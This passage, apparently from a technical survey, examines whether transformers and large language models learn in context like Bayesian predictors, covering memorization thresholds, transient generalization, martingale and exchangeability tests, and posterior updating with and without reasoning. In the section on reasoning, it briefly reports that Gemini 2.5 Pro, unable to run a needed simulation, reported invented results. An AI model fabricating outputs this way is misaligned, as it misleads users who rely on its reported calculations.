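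A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long, for 2 million steps, didn't shift the threshold. With fewer tasks, this transformer approached ridge regression and then turned away from it. The step at which it turned away grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling M should delay the turn by a factor of only 1.9. Above 1,024 tasks, it didn't turn away within 2 million steps, although the trend predicted that it would. Raventós and colleagues concluded that the learning dynamics differ above and below the threshold, but they acknowledged that no finite experiment can rule out a very late turn.

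The threshold depends on the network and the problem. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to about 65,000 in 32. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the main one had no effect.

### Transient generalization

Below the threshold, a network can generalize for a while and then lose the ability, which is called transient generalization. Singh and colleagues popularized the idea in 2023 with transformers that classified items. They at first took labels from the context, but gradually came to rely on labels memorized in training and could no longer handle new pairings of items and labels.

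Carroll and colleagues traced the same change on regression tasks, using two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. They trained each transformer on a different number of tasks, from one to unlimited. Each set of tasks contained all the smaller sets, so they could compare every transformer on a task that all of them had seen.

The fully trained transformers approximated the memorizing predictor with up to 128 tasks and ridge regression with 362 or more. With 182 or 256 tasks, they fell between the two. This threshold was far lower than those Raventós and colleagues found, though the tasks in both studies had eight dimensions.

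When networks were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again. Carroll and colleagues also reduced each network's predictions over training to a path in two dimensions, which captured 27.5% of the variation. With few tasks, the path led straight to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks grew, the path bent further toward ridge regression before ending at the memorizing predictor, and above the threshold it went to ridge regression and stayed there. One of the dimensions lined up with the difference between the two predictors, although the method used no information about either.

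They explain the detour with the free-energy formula, which favors the simpler solution until enough data accumulate. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the formula predicts no detour. With an intermediate number of tasks, memorizing is more accurate but also more complex. With many tasks, it is much more complex and only slightly more accurate.

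To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient of each fully trained network. For networks that memorized, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the detours began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, although networks went on memorizing up to 128. They suspect that these networks only partially approximated the memorizing predictor. If the plateau is real, rising complexity can't explain why the detours grew longer between 32 and 128 tasks, so the shrinking difference in loss would have to be the whole explanation.

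Other methods show the same pattern. Aswadi and colleagues found both the threshold and transient generalization in posteriors they recovered with predictive Monte Carlo. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. The model's loss on new tasks rose during training on 10 tasks and fell steadily during training on 100.

### A formula for the posterior odds

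Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off between loss and complexity into a formula that gives numerical predictions. It gives the log odds of the memorizing predictor M against the generalizing predictor G after N training steps on D tasks. The derivation has three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, an ideal learner's log odds start at the log prior odds and rise by an average of ΔL with each example, where ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is.
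2. Networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would. In many experiments, the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Adding this up over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so the formula replaces N with an effective amount of data, γN^(1−α).
3. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. The exponent β allows for the difference between a program's length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

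Together these give

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2

and the weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). More training increases the loss term. A larger number of tasks lengthens the list that M has to store, which increases the complexity term, and it also reduces ΔL, because the seen tasks cover the space of possible tasks more densely.

The second step is not rigorous, because the derivation divides by a predictor's average loss and then treats γ as a constant, even though that loss differs between the predictors and changes with the number of tasks.

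Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's Kolmogorov complexity by compressing its Python code and any stored data, such as the table of urns, with four standard programs and taking the smallest result. They left out the software library that both predictors use, so an operation that the library provides adds little to the estimate, even if it would be hard for a transformer to implement.

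Compressed file sizes are far too large to use directly as the complexity term. A table of 256 urns with eight probabilities each has 2,048 numbers and takes tens of thousands of bits. With a complexity term that large, the odds would reverse almost instantly. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the odds are equal after 10,000 steps. If the complexity term is 100, the odds go from 10 to 1 against memorizing to 10 to 1 in its favor between about 9,500 and 10,500 steps. If it is 5, the same change happens between about 2,900 and 21,300 steps. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed the exponent β from the formula, the predicted transition was much sharper than the real one. A β of 0.2 would reduce 50,000 bits to about 9.

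This makes the link to program length weaker than it looks. If β is below 1, the prior's total probability over all functions would be infinite, as it is for the prior based on the minimum weight norm. That isn't a problem when only two predictors compete, but it means β is a correction chosen to match the networks, not one derived from algorithmic information theory.

### Fit and predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings:

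- In the urn setting, the memorizing predictor works out which seen urn the balls came from, and the generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each ball type.
- The regression setting uses the two predictors given above.
- In the classification setting, the context contains noisy items with labels, followed by a noisy copy of one of them without its label. The memorizing predictor compares this last item with a stored list and ignores the context. The generalizing predictor copies the label of similar items in the context.

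They varied the context length, number of dimensions and network width, which gave 72 combinations. For each one, they trained transformers at 11 levels of task diversity and recorded predictions throughout training. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each combination, using 80% of the (N, D) pairs and holding out the rest.

The formula closely reproduced the transformers' predictions. The average R² was 0.97 in regression (1 would be a perfect fit), the average agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn setting. In all three settings, the posterior weights also had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the network's relative distance from the two predictors. This separate measure is 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one.

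The formula fits well with only three parameters, but that isn't strong evidence for each part of it, because any smooth curve that rises with N and falls with D might fit nearly as well. Removing parts of the formula worsened the fit, but the tests didn't include different explanations. The fits also exclude the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network, and cover only sequences from tasks seen in training.

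The predictions are a better test. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps at which the network should be halfway between the two predictors:

N* = (complexity term / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is greater than 1, so the time to memorization should grow faster than the number of tasks. The table uses invented values and an α of 0.5:

| Tasks | Complexity term | γΔL | Steps to equal odds |
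|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| 128 | 6 | 0.03 | 40,000 |
| 256 | 7 | 0.014 | 250,000 |

In the urn setting, the measured time to reach the crossover grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for up to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and up to 10 million with 512. The times for these two task counts departed from the predicted curve because progress toward memorizing had slowed. Behavior changed fastest near equal odds, as the formula also predicts.

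The M^0.47 trend that Raventós and colleagues found describes when a network is closest to ridge regression, while N* is when it is halfway to memorizing. A network can start to leave ridge regression early and still take a very long time to get halfway, so their slower-than-linear trend doesn't contradict the results for N*.

Wider networks memorized more. In the fits, β fell roughly exponentially as the feed-forward layers widened, which weakened the penalty for complexity. This agrees with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small transformer. The formula doesn't explain why β fell, because β comes from fitting each network's behavior.

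The account failed in three classification conditions with 16 dimensions, where transformers memorized small sets of items much more readily than the formula predicted. The code for the two predictors compressed to about the same size, but copying a label from the context is apparently harder for a transformer than storing a few items. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those conditions. The need for this correction indicates that compressed file size can be a poor measure of what is simple for a network.

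Training settings also affected how closely networks followed the formula. According to the formula, the weight on the memorizing predictor should eventually reach 1 whenever that predictor has the lower loss. With a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), some networks leveled off before that. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted curve, but in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000, even though changing the warm-up doesn't change either predictor's loss or complexity.

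### Does memorization always win in the end?

In both Bayesian accounts, the memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training data for any finite number of tasks, so enough data should always outweigh its extra complexity. Raventós and colleagues found instead that above the threshold, longer training brought transformers closer to ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues saw the same thing but did not determine why. The possible reasons they listed were insufficient training, limited capacity, a loss of the network's ability to change, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference.

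Wurgaft and colleagues reply that Raventós and colleagues looked only at the distance from ridge regression. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers came closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorizing one faster. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and a network's distance falls from 0.4 to 0.3 for ridge regression and from 0.9 to 0.75 for the memorizing predictor. Its relative distance rises from 0.25 to 0.275, a shift toward memorizing, even though the network is now closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to move away from ridge regression eventually, perhaps after very long training.

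The reply shows that moving closer to ridge regression doesn't rule out a drift toward memorizing, but not that the drift continues until the network memorizes. Its runs lasted 100,000 steps, while some in the original experiment lasted 2 million, and they used far fewer tasks than the thresholds in that experiment.

The two groups also disagree about the word "Bayesian", though both of their descriptions fit the same ridge-like behavior. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks in the training data, while Wurgaft and colleagues call it approximately Bayesian for a learner that also has a prior preference for simple predictors.

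Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give evidence that a transformer's capacity to memorize is limited. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols. Above about 94 chains, the transformers generalized first and memorized later. The delay grew steeply with the number of chains, and a curve fitted to it diverged at about 7,000 chains. The share of chains that a network memorized fell as the number of chains increased, and a linear fit to that share reached zero at about 5,000.

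Above such a limit, the network could not learn the memorizing predictor, so that predictor's lower loss would make no difference. In a simplified network, the limit depended mainly on the part that turns an identified chain into predictions. Removing one layer from that part lowered the limit tenfold. Both estimates for the full transformer are extrapolations, though, and a network trained on slightly more than 7,000 chains might still memorize after much longer training.

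Adding tasks usually leaves less data for each one, so the two effects need to be separated. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a group of less common tasks shared a tenth of the training data. As the group grew, the transformer stopped identifying these tasks from memory. When each task kept the same share of the data, the transformer continued to identify them from memory at every group size tested, up to 256. Capacity also mattered: widening the network from 32 to 512 raised the number of tasks at which the transition occurred from about 32 to nearly 400. Data per task is less likely to explain the much higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, because giving their transformer four times as much data for each task moved it further from memorizing.

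### Competition between circuits

Singh and colleagues, and Nguyen and Reddy, instead explained transient generalization as a competition between two circuits, which are groups of network components that together perform a computation. One circuit uses the context, and the other uses memorized information. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, the network learns to use the context faster than it memorizes. Memorization can later take over if training penalizes the context circuit in particular.

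Gibson and colleagues identified such circuits in their Markov chain transformers by cutting connections one at a time and measuring the effect on the predictions. The generalizing circuit was an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. The memorizing circuit combined information about neighboring symbols across the whole sequence into a list of numbers called a task vector. A later layer used this vector to retrieve the chain's transition table.

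To test whether the network represents which chain produced its input, researchers ran it on a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The network then predicted according to the second chain's table, which is evidence that it does represent the chain. A close match to the memorizing predictor couldn't establish this.

They explain the lower threshold, at about 94 chains, as a race between a memorizing circuit and an induction head. If the output is a weighted average of the two circuits, training increases the weight of whichever currently predicts better. The other circuit then contributes less to the output, so it receives smaller corrections and improves more slowly. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have been more accurate. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, but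 the time an induction head takes to form doesn't depend on the number of chains, so above some number the induction head forms first.

The average has the same form as the one Wurgaft and colleagues use, but speed of learning sets the weights. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting points. Almost all the networks either developed an induction head early or did not develop one within 50,000 steps. A theory that depends only on the data and the two predictors would give all 64 networks the same odds.

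They also slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the memorizing circuit the identity of the chain raised the threshold about tenfold. The second result would also follow from a theory based on complexity, since the hint makes memorizing simpler. The first is harder to explain that way, because slowing the induction head didn't change the predictors' losses or description lengths. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit new parameter values to the slowed networks, but their formula wouldn't have predicted the shift.

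The race has limits as a general explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues found transient generalization in the urn setting with a one-layer transformer, which never develops an induction head. Competition between other circuits could produce it there, but a theory of how induction heads form would not apply. Two predictors also aren't always enough. In the Markov chain setting, Gibson and colleagues' networks used only how often each symbol appeared early in training, and some then used those frequencies to identify a memorized chain, so the full account needs four predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula could accommodate the extra two.

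### Generalization as unfinished memorization

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that transient generalization doesn't require competing circuits or a choice between two separate solutions. They studied kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It can't learn new internal features, so it can't develop circuits, but it still generalized before memorizing on the regression task.

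Their explanation breaks the memorizing predictor into polynomial terms, which multiply together different numbers of the inputs and outputs in the context. Kernel methods of the kind they studied learn the terms in order of degree:

- The terms of degree one predict from the average of the training tasks and ignore the examples.
- The terms of degree three multiply each example's output by its input, add up the results and apply the sum to the new input. With a long context, this comes close to ridge regression.
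- Terms of higher degree pull the estimate toward the nearest training task. They depend on finer details of the set of tasks, beyond its average and its spread in each direction.

A learner that has reached degree three therefore generalizes because it hasn't finished memorizing, which Turnbull and Simon call underfitting. More tasks help it generalize because a larger sample from a Gaussian distribution looks more Gaussian, and the memorizing terms vanish when the set of tasks is exactly Gaussian.

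This leads to the unusual prediction that the shape of the task set should matter more than its size. To test this, they trained a network with fixed random features on just four tasks in three dimensions, which averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. The network began to do well on new tasks after about a million sequences, and it still hadn't memorized the four training tasks after a billion. Networks of this type are slow to memorize anything, so the experiment mainly shows that generalizing doesn't require many tasks.

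In a more informative test, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks, each with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. The sets differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which describe how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on an ordinary random set then began to memorize. Reducing the fourth-order statistics to 30% of their usual size delayed memorization, and when they were reduced to zero, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training.

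Neither of the earlier explanations predicts this result. Listing 256 tasks takes about the same number of bits for each set, and the memorizing predictors for the three sets differed only slightly in their loss on new tasks. A formula based on the length of the list and the average loss therefore gives little reason to expect such different delays. The theory of racing circuits doesn't currently include an effect of the task set's shape on the speed of memorizing, but it could, since a circuit that has to learn from weaker statistical differences would presumably form later.

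Turnbull and Simon's account also includes a preference for simplicity, but in their account the simple solution is a partial version of the complex one, and a network can stop at many points between them. A weighted average of two predictors could still match such a network closely, so the good fits that Wurgaft and colleagues report don't show which description is right. The polynomial theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs and hasn't been worked out for urns, Markov chains or language. It conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' view that the threshold reflects a change in how networks learn. If generalization is always unfinished memorization, their transformers trained on more than 32,768 tasks should eventually memorize those tasks if they have the capacity.

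## Whether large language models follow Bayes' rule

Researchers could calculate the right posterior for coins, urns and Markov chains because they had chosen the training distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution behind a large language model's training text, which is also why the GPT-4 test with two Boolean rules showed so little. If a language model predicts heads with probability 0.7 after five heads in ten tosses, it might be updating badly or updating correctly from a prior that favors heads.

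Researchers can still check whether a model's predictions are coherent, meaning that they could all come from a single prior. They can also put a prior and likelihoods in the prompt and check the resulting posterior. These tests bear on three different claims, which people often run together:

- **Exact equivalence.** Some prior exists from which Bayes' rule yields all of the model's predictions.
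- **Closeness.** The model's log loss is only slightly higher than that of some Bayesian predictor.
- **Correct use of a stated prior.** Given a prior and likelihoods in the prompt, the model outputs the right posterior.

A model whose predictions exactly match Bayesian inference under some prior might still misuse a prior stated in the prompt, because it might give little weight to what the prompt says about a coin. A model could also calculate the posterior from a stated prior perfectly while its ordinary predictions fit no prior at all.

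### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor treats observations as exchangeable if reordering them never changes the probability it gives to the whole sequence. Anyone who is sure that all the tosses come from one coin with a fixed bias must give head-tail-head the same probability as tail-head-head. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that a predictor that treats an unlimited sequence of tosses as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Shuffling the examples therefore tests whether such a prior exists, and the tester doesn't need to know what it is.

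A predictor that discounts old tosses fails this test. Suppose it starts with a count of one head and one tail, like the predictor for coins of every bias, but multiplies both counts by 0.8 before adding each new toss. After a head then a tail, the counts are 1.44 and 1.64, so it predicts heads with probability 0.47. After a tail then a head, it predicts heads with probability 0.53. The Bayesian predictor gives 0.5 for both orders.

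If a model samples the next toss from its own forecast and adds the result to the context, the forecast may rise or fall, but on average it should stay the same, because the model's own sample contains no information about the coin. This is the martingale property, and the two-coin predictor has it. After eight heads in ten tosses, its forecast is 0.63. A generated head would raise it to 0.66, and a generated tail would lower it to 0.57. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 0.63.

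A predictor might raise its probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.7 after a head and keep it at 0.6 after a tail. After one toss sampled from its own forecast, that probability averages 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66, so the forecast drifts toward heads without any new evidence.

Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some predictors that have it, such as the discounting predictor, are not exchangeable. From its starting forecast of 0.5, the discounting predictor moves to 0.69 or 0.31 with equal probability, so its expected next forecast is still 0.5. At every later step, too, its expected next forecast equals its current one. A model that passes a martingale test might therefore still depend on the order of its examples.

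### Martingale violations

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran these tests on models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model 50 simulated tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time and let it generate 25 or 100 more. They then compared the drift with the range expected from a Bayesian reference predictor.

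Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models violated the property more often over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it even over short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it in a text version with patients, symptoms and diagnoses.

Long continuations are a hard test for any approximate predictor. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would make at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. For this reason, Falck and colleagues gave more weight to the short continuations.

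A drug trial example illustrates the practical risk. Halfway through a trial of 100 patients, a company asks a language model to generate the other 50 outcomes, one at a time, and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. If the model isn't exchangeable, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's outcome first or last, even though the order carries no information.

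Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in large language models isn't Bayesian. Their evidence counts strongly against exact equivalence with a Bayesian who is certain that the examples are interchangeable, but it doesn't exclude one who has doubts about that. Ordinary text is full of lists with trends, streaks and invented "random" numbers, so an ideal predictor trained on it would give some weight to hypotheses in which order matters, and its forecasts could drift without violating Bayes' rule. Any model that gives a probability to every possible text obeys Bayes' rule with respect to those probabilities, so exact equivalence can be tested only after someone specifies which observations the model should treat as interchangeable.

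### The cost of incoherence in bits

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian. They measure the discrepancy as the extra prequential code length compared with a Bayesian reference. If the data come from the reference's distribution, the expected extra length is the sum of the KL divergences between the two predictors at each step.

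They then separate out the part that is due to order. Let b be the reference's prediction, q_g the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over all the orders considered. Then

average over g of KL(b, q_g) = KL(b, q̄) + J

where J is never negative and is zero if order makes no difference. The discounting predictor gave heads 0.47 for one order and 0.53 for the other. These average to 0.5, the Bayesian answer, so KL(b, q̄) is zero and the whole cost comes from J, which is 0.003 bits. A predictor can thus fail an exchangeability test outright and lose almost nothing.

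Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss for Qwen2.5, an open family of language models. After 256 coin tosses, the extra loss on the next toss was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. For sequences of four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are for a predictor that mixes 1% of a uniform guess into the model's probabilities.

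Low loss after 256 examples is weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule, because counting frequencies gives nearly the same forecasts by then. The methods differ when examples are few. After four examples, at least one of four equally plausible symbols may not have appeared, and raw frequencies would give it a probability of zero. In that setting, the 7-billion-parameter model's order-averaged predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to raw frequencies. They were about as close to frequencies with one added to each count as they were to the Bayesian reference. Adding one to each count is what a Bayesian with a uniform prior does, so the result supports the claim that the model is close to some Bayesian predictor but doesn't identify that predictor's prior.

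The benefit of averaging over orders also varies between tasks and models. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, averaging the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced its loss by only 0.003 bits per question. On 3,059 factual questions with passages of evidence in the prompt, averaging over orders of the passages reduced loss by 0.15 bits per token for the same model and by 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

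Part of this sensitivity comes from the way a transformer encodes positions. Chlon and colleagues reset the position numbers at the start of each example, so the numbers no longer indicated which example came first. This reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold on the coin task, though it raised the loss slightly. On a task where the first example had a special role, it raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. A general-purpose model needs order information for most text, even though that information only adds error on shuffled coin tosses.

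Even if the error per prediction is small, the problem with the drug trial remains, because the trial depends on long runs of the model's own output. Chlon and colleagues scored forecasts of data that the model did not generate.

### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions, a more usual task for a language model than coin tosses. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in its context, and read the probability of each option directly from the model's output at every step.

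On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt already contained five independently sampled answers. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to keep their forecasts stable, which reduced drift without lowering accuracy.

A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The property is also little evidence that a model learns from data, since a predictor that always gives option A a probability of 0.7 has it too. They suggest that the model's earlier answers summarize its uncertainty, which its later forecasts reproduce. If so, the forecasts become consistent with the earlier answers, but this doesn't show that the probabilities were justified.

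### Biased coins and stated biases

Tests with a coin of known bias can show how much a given amount of evidence changes a model's forecasts. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first measured the forecasts of several open models before any tosses, using 50 wordings. All of the models favored heads. Models without instruction tuning (later training to follow requests) gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% even when told that the coin "lands on heads X% of the time", whatever the value of X. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when X was 0 or 100.

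The models failed to use a stated prior but still learned from examples. Tosses in the prompt moved their forecasts much more than the prior did. As few as three made a clear difference, although even 100 didn't bring the forecasts fully into line with the coin's bias.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's probability of heads from 75% in the first 50 tosses to 25% in the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin didn't fit the models' forecasts well. Discounting old tosses, as in the earlier example, fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The researchers describe this as Bayesian updating over a shorter horizon. Discounting breaks exchangeability, but it is sensible for anyone who suspects that the coin might change.

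*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. It showed seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin tosses one at a time and compared their forecasts with those of a Bayesian who starts with every bias equally likely. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts were often too extreme, near 0% or 100% for coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time. A different prior can't explain much of this error, because after 100 tosses most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same forecast.

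The wording of the question might explain some of it. The experimenters asked the models to predict the next flip and took the probability of the answer "heads" as the forecast. A model trained to give the single best answer should answer "heads" every time for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Samanta and colleagues also found that smaller models could give visibly different forecasts when the same tosses came in one prompt instead of over many turns.

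Whether larger models are more Bayesian depends on the test. In Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, size made no clear difference across models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest often did worse. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) used statements in ordinary language and measured how closely changes in a model's probabilities agreed with Bayes' theorem. Across five families of models without instruction tuning, larger and more capable models agreed with it more closely.

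### Updating with and without reasoning

All these coin tests took the forecast directly from the model's next-token probabilities. Newer models can write out intermediate steps, usually called reasoning, before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared the two modes, mostly on mid-sized open models such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

One of their environments, ProteinWorld, tests how well a model uses a stated prior. Each world contains eight fictional classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, every probability distribution and the results so far, and the model must state the posterior. Because the experimenters invent each world, a model can't have memorized the answer.

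A smaller example with four classes that start out equally likely shows the difference. An experiment measures one attribute as −1.47. The attribute is normally distributed within each class, with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. The probability density at −1.47 is 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase, a likelihood ratio of about 29. The density is practically zero for the other two classes, so the correct posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

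Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. It favored the more probable hypothesis, but its odds of 1.8 to 1 reflected only 0.85 of the 4.9 bits of evidence. With reasoning, it worked through the densities one by one and gave 0.967 and 0.033.

The full experiments had the same pattern. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from the correct posterior after only a few results. By the end, the models gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the divergence from the correct posterior was close to zero however many results came in, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by a length limit. Filbry and colleagues also found that models kept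 rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens.

Reasoning alone failed on a harder version in which no formula gives the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, recognized that the problem needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. When the prompt forbade simulation, it used rough approximations instead. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. These are its posteriors for one problem with four classes:

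| Class | Reference | Reasoning and Python | Reasoning only | Simulation forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0 |

The zeros are especially harmful, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, whatever the later evidence.

This is strong evidence that current models can use a stated prior correctly when they can work through the calculation, but not that their next-token predictions are Bayesian. A person who works out a posterior on paper may likewise still have poor intuitions about coins.

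Filbry and colleagues' other environment, the game of 20 Questions, tests coherence. Nobody can specify the true likelihoods for every animal and question, so the experimenters derive the reference from the model. They ask it how likely each answer would be for each animal, multiply those probabilities, and compare the result with the model's judgment of the whole history. The two soon diverged without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned.

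A language model doesn't always do better by updating in line with its own likelihoods. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others, which followed a learned heuristic, often did better on the task. The researchers infer that the models' probabilities for the evidence were wrong. For instance, if a model rates a symptom as ten times likelier under one disease when it is only twice as likely, exact Bayesian updating will overshoot, and a rule that updates less may come closer to the truth.

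Coherence also depends on what the context contains. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related future events, sometimes in one conversation and sometimes in separate ones. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.23 and get back $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. With separate conversations, most of the 30 sets of questions allowed a Dutch book in nearly every condition. Within a single conversation, the rate was 10% for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

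The high rates overstate the problem somewhat, because the count includes inconsistencies of any size and the experimenters sampled the answers with some randomness. But they are still evidence against the idea that all of a model's stated forecasts come from a single fixed set of probabilities. Within one conversation, a model has access to its earlier numbers and can adjust later ones to fit them.

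### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also directly train a model toward Bayesian answers. Linlu Qiu and colleagues designed a task in which, over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has fixed preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a posterior over these preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

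*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B from that work. One was trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and the other on the users' true choices. On new users, the first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is close to chance. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model, so both passed a simple exchangeability test.

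Imitating a fallible assistant works better than learning from correct answers, partly because the training set is limited. Each true choice depends in part on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, while the Bayesian recommendation depends only on what the assistant has seen. With unlimited data, true choices would be enough to teach a network how likely each flight is to be the favorite, by the same idealized argument that applies to coin tosses. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since the flight most likely to be the user's favorite isn't always the one with the highest expected value.

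Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear readouts to recover the Bayesian assistant's posterior from a network's activations. The readouts worked in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and worked better in the one trained on Bayesian recommendations. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced part of its activations with an average pattern from users who, for example, strongly preferred low prices. They then checked whether the network's recommendation changed in exactly the cases where the Bayesian assistant's would have.

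The model trained on Bayesian recommendations responded correctly 77% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained on true choices scored 52%, close to chance, even though the readouts had detected information about preferences in it. The successful edits covered eight layers and 33 tokens. Editing one token in one layer had no effect, so the network doesn't seem to store its estimate of the user's preferences in any single place.

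Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the preferences they had read from each network into the Bayesian formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the network was already using its estimates about as well as the formula could. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that network contained information about the user that it did not use in its own recommendations.

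## When the training data contradict themselves

A language model's training text includes documents that give incompatible answers to the same question. No consistent account of the facts fits all of them, so a good predictor has to allow for several sources, some of which are wrong.

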